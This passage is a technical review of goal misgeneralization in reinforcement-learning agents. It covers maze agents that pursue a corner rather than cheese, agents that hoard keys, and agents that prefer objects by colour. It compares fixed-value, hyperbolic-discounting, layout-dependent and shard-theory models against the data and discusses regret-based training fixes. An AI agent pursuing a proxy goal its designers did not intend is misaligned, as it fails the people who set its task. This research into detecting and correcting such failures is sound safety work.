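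In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the game and described the agent's apparent goal with fixed rewards of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. In their version, the episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the keys allow, so the detour in the example is optimal for any η below about 0.96.

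They also point out that an agent that cares only about chests may make a short detour to pick up several keys at once so that it reaches later chests sooner. Taking a key before a chest is therefore only weak evidence that the agent values keys for their own sake, while collecting surplus keys is clear evidence. Since their test mazes had three chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many keys the agent carried on average and treated more than three as a sign of misplaced priorities. That measurement addresses the first question, but answering the second would require estimating η from some of the mazes and checking whether it predicts the order of collection in others.

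### A preferred order of keys

A similar game, Heist, has a gem behind up to three locks. The agent needs the blue key first, then the green, then the red. A researcher at the University of Cape Town trained a small network on this game for a master's thesis, then put the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in about 93% of trials.

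This is another case of wrong values, or at least of a habit that no longer serves the purpose of the game. Fixed values can fit it easily. If the arms are equally long, discounting affects all four objects equally and the agent should choose the most valuable one. Suppose the noise takes the logarithmic form described earlier and the other three objects share the remaining 7% equally. The blue key then has to be worth 40 times as much as each of the others at β = 1, but only about 45% more at β = 10.

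However, in training the blue key always came before the green one, and the green one before the red one, so the agent may be following that order regardless of distance rather than weighing values.

One test is to put the blue key farther away than the green one and see whether the agent switches to green. If it does, and the switch depends on the difference in steps, that favors the discounted fixed-value model over the list. If the agent keeps choosing the blue key, we learn little, because a patient agent that values the blue key twice as much as the green one would choose it at any distance the maze allows, just as an agent with a list would.

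Comparing the objects in pairs at equal distances would help to separate the two. Under either form of noise described earlier, fixed values make the odds multiply:

odds(blue : red) = odds(blue : green) × odds(green : red)

Suppose the agent prefers blue to green in 93% of trials and green to red in 93%. Each preference has odds of about 13 to 1, and these should multiply to give odds of about 177 to 1 for blue over red, or 99.4%. An agent that follows a list and slips in 7% of trials would choose blue over red only 93% of the time. If the odds did multiply, the next test would be to vary the distances. The number of extra steps that the agent accepts to get blue instead of red should equal the number for blue instead of green plus the number for green instead of red. The 93% figure comes from mazes with all four objects present, so it can't show whether the odds multiply or the extra steps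 add up.

The network's activations give some support to the list. In several channels, the average activation jumps each time the agent collects a key, so it tracks the stage of the game. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent took the green key in 94% of trials and still found its way through the maze. The researcher thinks the added amount imitates a later stage, when the green key would be next. If so, the network detects the current stage and steers the agent towards the target for that stage, with no need to compare four values. But the earlier caution about edits applies here too, since the network may not normally choose its target this way.

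### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this result. The game shrinks the picture before the network receives it, which makes the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent with no preference could therefore take the gem more often because it sees the gem more often. If the two objects vanish independently and the agent goes to whichever one it can see, an indifferent agent would take the gem about 65% of the time, and an agent that always prefers the gem would take it about 85% of the time. The observed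 89% is close to the second figure, so the preference was probably real, but the baseline for an indifferent agent should be 65%, not 50%.

To study such preferences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects that are always visible. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested each on 1,000 mazes per pair of objects. A competent agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. Since an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, they counted 80% as a full preference.

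Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained the first 100 agents with the same procedure and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The researchers trace most of this variation to how images encode colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel. Training doesn't favour either channel, but an agent that relies on the green one will later favour green objects.

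Training runs that look equally successful can therefore produce agents with different values. A different set of fixed values could still describe each of the 100 agents, so the variation between runs is not evidence for or against a single trained agent having fixed values.

The comparisons between pairs of objects test whether an individual agent's values are fixed. If they are, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Some agents with unusual preferences meet this requirement. For example, one agent trained on a yellow line preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, a ranking that three fixed numbers can represent.

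Another agent seemed to violate transitivity by slightly preferring cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the cycle almost certainly a statistical artefact. All three preferences were within 5 percentage points of an even split, and the standard error with 1,000 mazes per comparison is about 1.6 points. The agent was also one of 512 that they searched for unusual behaviour.

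Another outlier is harder to explain with fixed values. This agent had learned to reach a white line, but it became much worse at doing so when the maze contained two white lines. Under the discounted fixed-value model, a second copy of the goal should never slow the agent down. The agent should go to the nearer line, and each step towards it should strengthen its preference for that line. The agent may struggle because it never saw two lines in training, but if so, fixed values and step distances alone don't describe its behavior.

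We don't know whether these agents discount. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report preferences averaged over all mazes, not separated by distance, and distances hardly vary in a 5×5 maze. Their results are compatible with a stable ranking in most agents but don't show how many extra steps an agent would walk for the object it prefers.

### Training on the mazes where the agent fails

The agents above learned the wrong values because their training gave them little or no reason to learn the right ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to correct this in their experiments. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese in a 13×13 maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in most training mazes and can be anywhere in the rest.

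If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most about 1% of the best possible reward. Ordinary training, which draws mazes at fixed frequencies, may never correct such a small loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore compared it with methods based on regret, the difference between the best possible discounted reward in a maze and what the current policy gets:

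regret(π, maze) = max_π′ V(π′, maze) − V(π, maze)

Here V is the expected discounted reward of a policy in that maze. A second program, the adversary, keeps a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and trains the mouse on them more often. If the mouse ignores cheese away from the corner, mazes with cheese there have high regret and soon become common in training.

They proved that, in an idealized case, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also earns an average reward within ε of the best possible on any later mix of mazes from the same game. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most a fraction ε of the training mazes, a policy can come within ε of the best training reward and still pursue the corner instead of the cheese.

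In practice, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the mazes had cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest, which could edit existing mazes and calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked even at one maze in 100,000. With a cruder estimate of regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task, because the adversary misidentified which mazes had high regret. If no training maze had cheese outside the corner, the regret-based methods also failed, unless the adversary could move the cheese.

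How the picture represented an object also mattered. In another game, the mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish. Even ordinary training was fairly robust when one input channel showed the dish's position, but the mouse was much more likely to pursue the dish when several channels repeated that information.

Different training can correct the values. But a mouse that always goes to the cheese is a trivial case for the discounted fixed-value model. If the corner is worth nothing, the mouse has no trade-off to make, so any discount factor fits.

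The partly corrected mice are more useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each of their policies in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, so the distance from the start to the corner was constant. The discounted fixed-value model predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese whenever the cheese is within a certain number of steps of the start, in any direction. Apart from noise, the cheese should therefore be farther from the start in every failure than in any success.

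Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead describe "blind spots", cheese positions where some of the policies do badly. A blind spot closer to the start than positions where the mouse succeeds would contradict the model, unless the mouse had trouble finding its way there. They published their results as heatmaps and did not compare them with step distances. Each heatmap shows one training run, so an isolated blind spot may be an accident of that run. Still, this design is closer to the test we need than random mazes are, because only the position of the cheese changes.

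### Would a stronger learner simply find the cheese?

A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's analysis doubted that the maze network was strong enough to show how more capable agents make decisions. The commenter expected that, as agents improve, describing them as cheese-finders would become simpler and more accurate than using shard theory. To test this, the commenter proposed training an agent on the same mazes with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains separate networks to model the environment, estimate value and choose actions.

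Turner replied that the maze network was already strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in almost every training maze, and a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer learned to do so too. He expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but still to miss the cheese in some test mazes. The maze agent's success rate in the first write-up was 69%, and the two gave these views on how DreamerV3 would compare:

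| DreamerV3's success rate in test mazes | The reader | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Would bet at even odds | Somewhat surprised |
| Above 99% | About 20% likely | Very surprised |

The reader also predicted that the three distances in the regression would mostly stop mattering, because the agent would rarely miss the cheese. The exchange ended without an experiment.

They disagreed about the training mazes too. The reader thought a slight change, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner, might be enough to produce a pure cheese-finder. Turner doubted that most slight changes would do this, but he thought there was a good chance the agent would seek cheese across the whole maze if training used 25 random squares for the cheese instead of the 5×5 region.

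Later experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues give each of them some support. Under ordinary training, placing the cheese randomly in 10% of the mazes was enough to correct the mouse, but 1% was not. Their mazes are smaller and contain loops, so the percentages may not carry over. They also didn't use DreamerV3, so it remains unclear whether a stronger learner needs fewer mazes with randomly placed cheese.

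Even a DreamerV3 agent that found the cheese every time would not show that the discounted fixed-value model describes agents with two goals, because, like the corrected mice, it would no longer have a second goal. A better test would give a strong learner a different reward for reaching each of two objects and end the episode when it reached either one. We would then know which values and discount factor the agent ought to have, and could check whether its choices in unfamiliar mazes matched them.

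### When a delay buys computation

DreamerV3's model of the environment is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next. Experiments with Sokoban show that memory makes an agent's detours harder to interpret. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a trained network that sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. The paper attributes most of these circles to the network still computing its plan. The original version of the network had no action for standing still, so walking in circles was its only safe way to gain time. Giving the network extra computation steps before it acts also improves its play. Someone who inferred the agent's goals from its movements might instead conclude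 that it values the squares on the circle, that it barely discounts future rewards, or that it changed its mind.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) shows how a network of this kind can use the time. Some of its channels store future moves. A high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. The network extends these planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and puts negative values at obstacles. A few more steps give it more time to extend and correct the paths.

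An agent that maximizes discounted reward may gain from moving in a circle to get more time for computation. If γ is 0.999 and a circle takes six steps, the delay lowers the discounted reward by about 0.6%, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving the level from 80% to 81%. The agent can also change direction afterwards without violating dynamic consistency, because the extra computation has given it new information.

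The maze network has no memory, so it can't use a delay this way. If it systematically turned back on the way to the cheese, we couldn't explain this as time spent planning. With a recurrent agent, we would first have to test that explanation by letting it compute for several steps without moving and seeing whether the reversals disappeared.

### Language models in grid worlds

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models, which receive the maze as text and answer with moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a model's moves with the shortest route to a goal. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with six wall densities, from open floor to mazes without loops. The model makes ten attempts at each of ten random grids for every combination of size and density, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

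This design varies the distance to the goal and the complexity of the route, but every grid has only one goal. It can show whether the model moves efficiently toward the place it is told to reach, but not how many extra steps the model would accept for a more valuable goal.

The time limit would also be a problem in a test with two goals. Each attempt stops after 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, to filter out cases where the agent gets stuck moving back and forth. Such movement is probably just a failure to navigate when there is one goal, but with two it could be the preference reversal that the discounted fixed-value model rules out. The experimenters would therefore need to keep those attempts and examine them.

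## Richer utility functions that might fit the behaviour

The discounted fixed-value model can't explain why the mouse takes cheese less often when it is far from the corner in straight-line distance. But this model is only the simplest utility function with two goals, and a richer one might fit the behaviour better.

A richer function has more parameters, so it will usually fit at least as well even if it is wrong. With logarithmic noise, the mouse's choices determine only two numbers for the discounted fixed-value model, the threshold in steps and how sharply the choice changes around it. These are the baseline for the parameter counts below.

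### Value for being near the corner

Grietzer and Turner proposed one alternative themselves. In their model, the mouse receives value on every turn, and more of it the closer it is to the top right. Sharing a square with the cheese adds a constant amount. The mouse discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Grietzer and Turner were somewhat sceptical that such a model would predict behaviour accurately in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

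They described the function only in words. One way to write the value of a turn spent on square x is

u(x) = 1/(1 + straight-line distance from x to the corner) + b·[x is the cheese's square]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The mouse maximizes the sum of γᵗ·u over all future turns t.

Suppose the bonus b is 0.7. The mouse can wait anywhere, because one of its five actions is to do nothing. Waiting in the corner gives 1.0 per turn. Waiting on cheese one square from the corner gives 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so staying on the cheese is better. If the cheese is nine squares from the corner, waiting there gives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, so the corner is better.

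The small example maze and its two edits show how this works when the mouse also has to walk. The middle columns give the discounted total for each destination, counted from the first step after the decision square, with γ = 0.9 and b = 0.7:

| Maze | Wait on cheese | Wait in corner | Smallest one-time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 4.57 | 13.6 |
| Shorter path to the cheese | 5.73 | 4.57 | 6.9 |
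| Cheese nearer the corner | 4.66 | 4.57 | 13.0 |

The mouse goes to the corner in the original maze and to the cheese in both edited ones. The discounted fixed-value model can produce the first change but not the second, because the second edit doesn't change either step distance. Mini and colleagues say that optimal policies would generally depend only on step distance. That is true if value comes only from reaching a goal, but here every square has its own value, so straight-line distance to the corner affects even a perfect planner's choices.

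This function therefore reproduces both well-supported effects. It can also explain why the mouse walked four steps for cheese near the corner but would not walk two for cheese far from it. It might explain some cases where the mouse settles short of the corner, too. A dead end can be two squares from the corner in a straight line but many steps away on foot, so an impatient mouse would stay there.

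This explanation depends on the mouse not knowing that eating the cheese ends the episode. If it knew, it would expect no further turns near the corner after eating the cheese. The cheese would then be worth almost the same wherever it lay, and the straight-line effect would nearly disappear. It is odd to assume this ignorance in a network whose successful training episodes all ended at the cheese.

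The function doesn't reproduce the weak effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. The formula doesn't include that distance, so the distance can matter only by changing which squares the mouse crosses, and therefore how much value it collects. The function also rules out turning back, because it gives every square a fixed value and discounts exponentially.

The function has three parameters (b, γ and the noise parameter β), one more than the baseline. The data could constrain them quite tightly. If we ignore the value collected on the way, moving the cheese from 15 squares to 5 squares from the corner is worth about 13 steps at γ = 0.99, but only about one step at γ = 0.9. The function also predicts that the cheese's distance from the corner matters mostly when it is small, because 1/(1 + distance) flattens out quickly, so moving the cheese from 25 squares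 to 20 should hardly matter.

#### If the cheese adds its value only once

Grietzer and Turner don't say whether the cheese adds its value on every turn the mouse spends there or only on the first. If it adds value only once, the mouse has no reason to stay and would plan to fetch the cheese and then walk on to the corner.

By taking this detour, a very patient mouse loses the value of 2·d_c turns in the corner, minus whatever it collects during the detour. The last column of the table gives the smallest bonus that makes the detour worthwhile. Halving the path to the cheese roughly halves this bonus, from 13.6 to 6.9, but moving the cheese nearer the corner lowers it by only 4%.

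With a one-time bonus, even a mouse with γ = 0.999 cares a lot about the number of steps to the cheese. The discounted fixed-value model could explain this only if the two goals had nearly equal values. But the one-time bonus makes the corner's influence far too weak to match the regressions, where the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner was the strongest predictor. The version with a bonus on every turn therefore looks more promising.

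### Goal values that depend on the maze's layout

A more direct repair is to give up the assumption that cheese has the same value in every maze. Let r be the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and suppose the value of the cheese shrinks by a constant percentage for each square of r. With logarithmic noise, the log-odds of choosing the cheese are

ln odds = c₀ − c₁·(d_c − d_k) − c₂·r

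where c₁ stands for β·ln(1/γ) and c₂ measures how quickly the cheese loses value. This requires three numbers. Adding a term for the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese requires a fourth, and the function then covers the weak effect too.

The formula is a logistic regression. The three-distance regression by Mini and colleagues is nearly the same, but it leaves out the steps to the corner. Grietzer and Turner's regression with the steps from cheese to corner is closer still, and its signs agree with the formula. The only difference is that the formula requires d_c and d_k to have equal and opposite effects, while the regression lets them differ. If that restriction holds, the coefficient for d_c, in log-odds per step, should be minus twice the coefficient for the steps between cheese and corner. The published coefficients appear to be per standard deviation,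 so converting them requires the standard deviations of both distances.

Layout-dependent values therefore fit the regression results almost by construction, so the fit explains little. The function doesn't explain why cheese should lose value away from the corner, and we could just add another term if another property of the maze turned out to matter.

The corner's value may also depend on the layout, since the mouse is more attracted to the top right when the maze extends closer to that corner of the board. Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks a "priority" for going there, and that adding their top-right vector raises it. In the formula, V_k would increase as the maze's corner gets closer to the board's corner. A 15×15 maze is centred on the 25×25 board, so its corner is five squares short of the edge in both directions, whereas a 25×25 maze fills the board.

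This could explain why the mouse finds cheese in the bottom-right corner much less often in the largest mazes. It also complicates the main regression, because cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze. Some of the apparent effect of r may therefore come from a stronger pull towards the corner in large mazes. The hand-edited mazes are evidence against this explaining the whole effect, since those edits changed r within a maze.

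#### Values that change as the mouse moves

Unlike r, the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese changes as the mouse moves. If we measure it once, at the decision square, the value of the cheese is still fixed for that maze. If we measure it again at each step, the cheese can lose value while the mouse is on its way there.

In a wider version of the example maze, the corridor to the cheese runs two squares farther to the right before it doubles back. The cheese is 12 steps from the decision square but still 2.8 squares away in a straight line. After six steps, the mouse is at the far end of the corridor, 4.5 squares from the cheese. Those six steps have raised the cheese's advantage by a factor of 1/γ¹², so the mouse turns back only if the extra 1.6 squares lower the cheese's value by a larger factor.

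At γ = 0.9, the cheese would have to lose about 54% of its value per square for the mouse to turn around. At γ = 0.999, a loss of about 0.7% would be enough if the two goals were almost equally attractive to begin with. A patient mouse is therefore much easier to turn around. If the trained mouse never reverses in such corridors, either it is fairly impatient or the weak straight-line effect is close to zero.

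### Other ways of discounting

We could also keep the goal values fixed and change how they shrink with delay. Hyperbolic discounting divides a value by 1 + k·t, where t is the delay and k sets how quickly the value falls. Its best-known consequence is the preference reversal. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366.

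Suppose that in the maze k = 1, the cheese is worth 4 and lies 2 steps away, and the corner is worth 10 and lies 8 steps away. The discounted values are 4/3 ≈ 1.33 for the cheese and 10/9 ≈ 1.11 for the corner, so the mouse prefers the cheese. If both are ten steps farther away, the values are 4/13 ≈ 0.31 and 10/19 ≈ 0.53, so it prefers the corner. With exponential discounting, the extra ten steps would multiply both values by γ¹⁰ and leave the preference unchanged.

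#### Why a mouse might discount this way

Fedus and colleagues explain hyperbolic discounting through risk. Suppose an agent faces a known, constant rate λ of dying. It survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If the agent doesn't know λ, it has to average this survival probability over the possible rates. If the probability of each rate falls exponentially as the rate increases, the average is exactly the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + k·t). They use the same idea to build a hyperbolic agent, which learns many value estimates with different discount factors and combines them.

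Something like this could happen in the maze even if the network doesn't represent risk. Earlier, a constant rate of slips looked like exponential discounting. Suppose instead that the mouse completes each step with probability 0.99 in half the mazes (the easy ones) and 0.9 in the other half. Averaged over all mazes, the first step lowers its chance of success by 5.5%, but the twenty-first lowers it by only 2.2%, because by then most of the remaining successes are in the easy mazes. The rate at which the mouse reaches the cheese could therefore look like hyperbolic discounting even if the mouse didn't discount.

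#### What hyperbolic discounting would change in a maze

As the earlier algebra showed, no discount curve that declines with delay can produce an effect of straight-line distance or make the mouse turn back on the branch to the cheese. Hyperbolic discounting therefore cannot explain the strongest effect in the data.

Hyperbolic discounting does predict a difference between mazes. Adding ten steps to both branches shifts the choice towards whichever goal is farther from the decision square, because the extra steps lengthen its delay by a smaller proportion. But this does little to explain the failures with cheese in the bottom-right corner of large mazes. With k = 1, the choice depends on the ratio (1 + d_c)/(1 + d_k). On the shortest possible paths from the start, this is 15/29 ≈ 0.52 in a 15×15 maze and 25/49 ≈ 0.51 in a 25×25 maze, so maze size should make almost no difference if the paths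 part near the start.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways for an agent to deal with preferences that change over time. A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start. A naïve agent does what currently looks best, assuming it will carry out the rest of its plan. A sophisticated agent foresees its own changes of mind. In their example, a naïve agent buys a gym membership to exercise and then goes home, while a sophisticated agent doesn't buy one.

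In the maze with the reversal, a resolute mouse that starts ten steps before the decision square goes to the corner. Naïve and sophisticated mice both go to the cheese, because the only real choice is at the decision square.

The mouse could be resolute even though its network has no memory. Skalse and Abate show that resolute behaviour can require knowing how much time has passed, but the mouse always starts in the bottom left, so the picture shows how far it has come, unless it has wandered. We could recognize a resolute mouse because its choice should depend on the number of steps between the start and the decision square. Mini and colleagues did not include this distance among the eleven features they tried.

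The resolute version may make the main problem worse. When the cheese is near the corner, the decision square is probably far from the start. In that case, a resolute mouse should take the cheese less often if the corner is farther from the decision square than the cheese is, but the real mouse takes it more often.

Hyperbolic discounting needs three numbers: k, β and the ratio of the goal values. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows how to estimate the parameters of a discount function from observed decisions. Its method works in continuous time, so it would need some adapting for a mouse that moves one square at a time.

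#### A separate discount rate for each goal

Another option is exponential discounting with one factor for the cheese and another for the corner. The mouse takes the cheese when

γ_c^(d_c)·V_c > γ_k^(d_k)·V_k

This also needs three numbers. It lets steps to the cheese matter much more than steps to the corner, as they seem to in Grietzer and Turner's regression with five distances. It doesn't explain the effects of straight-line distance.

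Preferences can reverse here too. Suppose the cheese is worth 10 before discounting, with γ_c = 0.9, and the corner is worth 5, with γ_k = 0.99. At a decision square 4 steps from the cheese and 10 from the corner, their discounted values are 6.6 and 4.5. Ten steps earlier, they were 2.3 and 4.1, so the agent would have preferred the corner.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how much trouble separate discount factors can cause when an agent can pursue both goals in turn. In its example, an agent chooses every day between work and play. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The total discounted value is 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, and 3.20 for playing one day and then working forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans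 to work from tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it keeps playing and ends up with the worst of the three plans. Similarly, a mouse with separate discount factors might stay near the corner forever, always planning to go for the cheese after one more turn.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose we combine several goals into one preference that satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, stays consistent over time, and is indifferent between two options whenever every goal is. The axioms and the indifference condition force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every situation. After one step, each goal's part of the sum has shrunk by its own discount factor, but consistency over time requires the whole sum to shrink by a single factor. Both can hold for all possible goals only if the discount factors are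 equal.

Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After each step, we multiply every goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. In the example, one day of play leaves play with a weight of 0.5 and work with 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. Pitis's method needs to store only one additional number per goal, which records how much that goal's weight has shrunk so far.

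With these weights, the mouse keeps the ranking it had at the start, so it becomes a resolute mouse and the same test applies. Pitis also describes a compromise in which the old weights fade at a rate set by a parameter η. At η = 1 the mouse keeps its first ranking throughout, and at η = 0 it ranks the goals afresh at every step. This would add a fourth number to fit, but η would measure how much of the mouse's original ranking survives until the decision square.

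### Shards whose influence depends on context

Grietzer and Turner favour a description that doesn't start from a utility function. Shard theory began as an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that reinforcement has formed. For example, if a person finds it rewarding to see a friend smile, the thoughts that led them to meet the friend become stronger, and the person develops an influence towards friendship that is active in similar situations.

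Grietzer and Turner picture the maze network's decisions as made by coalitions of shards, simple learned parts whose influence varies with the context. One shard would push towards the cheese and another towards the top right. During training, moves clearly aimed at the cheese almost always led to cheese that was close to both the mouse and the top right. They suspect that the network learned both conditions as matters of degree, so the cheese shard weakens gradually as a maze departs from them. The network may also have learned several measures of closeness, including the number of steps and straight-line distance.

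They prefer this description for two reasons. They weakly suspect that the mouse's priorities change with its location, though the published maps don't settle this. They also argue that even if its priorities are fixed within each maze, the matching utility function would have to value the cheese and the corner according to a "strange" mixture of maze properties. Shard theory might describe the same thing more compactly, because it explains the mixture as a measure of how much the maze resembles the situations in which training reinforced each shard.

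#### A formula for two shards

To compare shards with the other candidates, we need a formula. Suppose that each shard adds to the score of the moves it favours, and that the log-odds at the decision square are the difference between the two contributions:

ln odds = a·e^(−r/ℓ − d_c/m) − A_k

Here a is the cheese shard's full strength, ℓ and m set how quickly it weakens with the two distances, and A_k is the strength of the corner shard. With a = 4, ℓ = 10, m = 20 and A_k = 1, the mouse sets off for the cheese 58% of the time in the original example maze. The shorter path raises this to 64%, and moving the cheese nearer the corner raises it to 67%. The formula reproduces both well-supported effects with four numbers, and would need a fifth to reproduce the weakly supported one.

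Written this way, the shard description is no more compact than layout-dependent values, which take three numbers to describe the same two effects. The two descriptions are also hard to tell apart at the decision square, because both let the pull of the cheese vary with distances in the maze. They differ more clearly elsewhere if the shards respond to the mouse's current position and don't plan ahead, because the mouse could then turn back partway to the cheese.

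Shard theory would be more compact if we could calculate each shard's strength from the training mazes instead of fitting it. We might measure how similar each test maze is to the training mazes and use a single number for how fast a shard weakens as similarity falls. The same number should then work for all the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with different cheese regions.

The existing evidence isn't encouraging for this version. The distance between cheese and corner should have much less effect on a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region, but the rough regressions show no such decline. Based on resemblance to training, the team also expected less cheese-seeking when the decision square was far from the top right, but the coefficient on that distance was positive.

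#### The objection that shard theory is too vague

Critics have asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function that applies only in certain contexts, or some other mathematical object. They argue that without a definition, it is hard to tell which observations would count against the theory. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision and said that this was why he had started the maze project. He also pointed out that an informal theory can yield predictions that others can grade, such as that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the top right.

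That prediction was right, but many theories are compatible with it, including the discounted fixed-value model. Shard theory's vagueness matters more when we choose between the candidates. Grietzer and Turner describe shards as having voting power. LawrenceC, in a summary of shard theory, says that shards don't vote on actions directly but make "bids" to a planner, using strategies that have worked before. Direct votes give a formula like the one above and may make the mouse turn back. If a planner weighs the bids once and then carries out a plan, the mouse would behave as if its values depended on the layout, and wouldn't turn back. Both count as shard theory, so seeing the mouse turn back, or never seeing it, would refute only one version.

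*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging each of the theory's related claims separately. For the maze agent, one claim is that resemblance to training determines how strongly each goal attracts the mouse, and another is that this attraction changes as the mouse moves. Either could be true without the other. We could test the first with the networks trained on different cheese regions and the second with maps of the policy along the cheese branch.

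### How to fit and compare them

Mini and colleagues report only logistic regressions, and neither they nor Grietzer and Turner fitted any of these four candidates as a full model of the mouse's choices. Layout-dependent values come closest to having been fitted, because their formula is nearly the same as the one used in the regressions.

Fitting them is feasible, since Mini and colleagues published their code and data. The best quantity to fit would be the probability of the first move towards the cheese at each decision square, which is free of both sampling noise and later slips. Each candidate could be fitted on some of the mazes and scored on the others. Random mazes might not separate the candidates well, because their distances tend to change together, but a few kinds of edit would:

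| Test | Value near corner (every turn) | Layout-dependent values | Other discounting | Shards (formula above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese nearer the corner, same steps | More cheese | More cheese | No change | More cheese |
| Ten more steps on both branches | Little change | No change | Shift towards one goal | Less cheese |
| Longer walk from start to decision square | No change | No change | Change if resolute | No change |
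| Turning back on the cheese branch | No | No, if fixed within the maze | No | Possible |

The shift in the second test would be towards the goal farther from the decision square under hyperbolic discounting, and towards the goal with the larger discount factor under separate discount rates. The first test already gives evidence against changing only the discounting, because Grietzer and Turner found in informal edits that cheese nearer the corner attracts the mouse more. The second test would be the most useful next step because it could distinguish the shard formula from layout-dependent values without a search for mice that turn back.

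## What fitting a utility function to behaviour can prove

The candidates so far have between two and five free numbers. Without such a limit, we can find a utility function to fit any possible mouse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a construction for any deterministic policy, meaning a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. The reward is 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. The policy then collects 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it is optimal whatever the discount factor.

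The construction works equally well for a mouse that turns back halfway to the cheese or paces between two squares forever. So some utility function fits even the patterns of behaviour that would refute the discounted fixed-value model.

A reward function can reproduce the trained policy even though the policy is probabilistic. One way is to use a version of Boltzmann noise in which Q, the value of an action, assumes that later choices will be noisy too. If we set the reward for each action to ln(p)/β, where p is the probability that the network gives to that action, the value of all later choices is zero and the model reproduces the network exactly.

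Such a reward function only copies the network's output. To find the reward for a move in a new maze, we would first have to run the network there, so the function can't help us predict what the network will do.

### Restrictions that give the question content

We can rule out such copies by requiring the utility function to place value only on goal objects, use the same values in every maze, have few parameters, and predict the mouse's choices in mazes not used to fit it.

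If value comes only from goal objects, the function can't reward actions, so it can't explain some behaviour, even if we let every square have a value. For example, a mouse might pace between squares A and B. Its discounted total is a weighted average of what it would get by standing still on A and by moving to B and staying there. An average can't be larger than both, so whatever values the squares have, pacing can at best tie with the better of the two alternatives.

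Requiring the same values in every maze matters because we can always find values that fit a single choice in one maze. Whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, we can assign the higher value to the one it chose. Only choices from several mazes together can be inconsistent with fixed values, as taking the four-step detour and refusing the two-step one probably are.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A task may be expressible by some reward function in each of several environments, even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a common reward function for a finite set of environments, if one exists. For a noiseless mouse with fixed goal values, the check is much simpler, because it only has to test whether one threshold sorts all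 the mazes.

The limit on parameters excludes functions that fit the recorded choices but can't be tested on unseen mazes. For example, a function with a separate value ratio for each of the 5,239 mazes could fit all of them, but it would make no prediction for the next maze. A formula that lowers the value of cheese by a fixed percentage for each square of distance from the corner does give a prediction, because we can measure that distance before the mouse moves.

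### What a reward function can express

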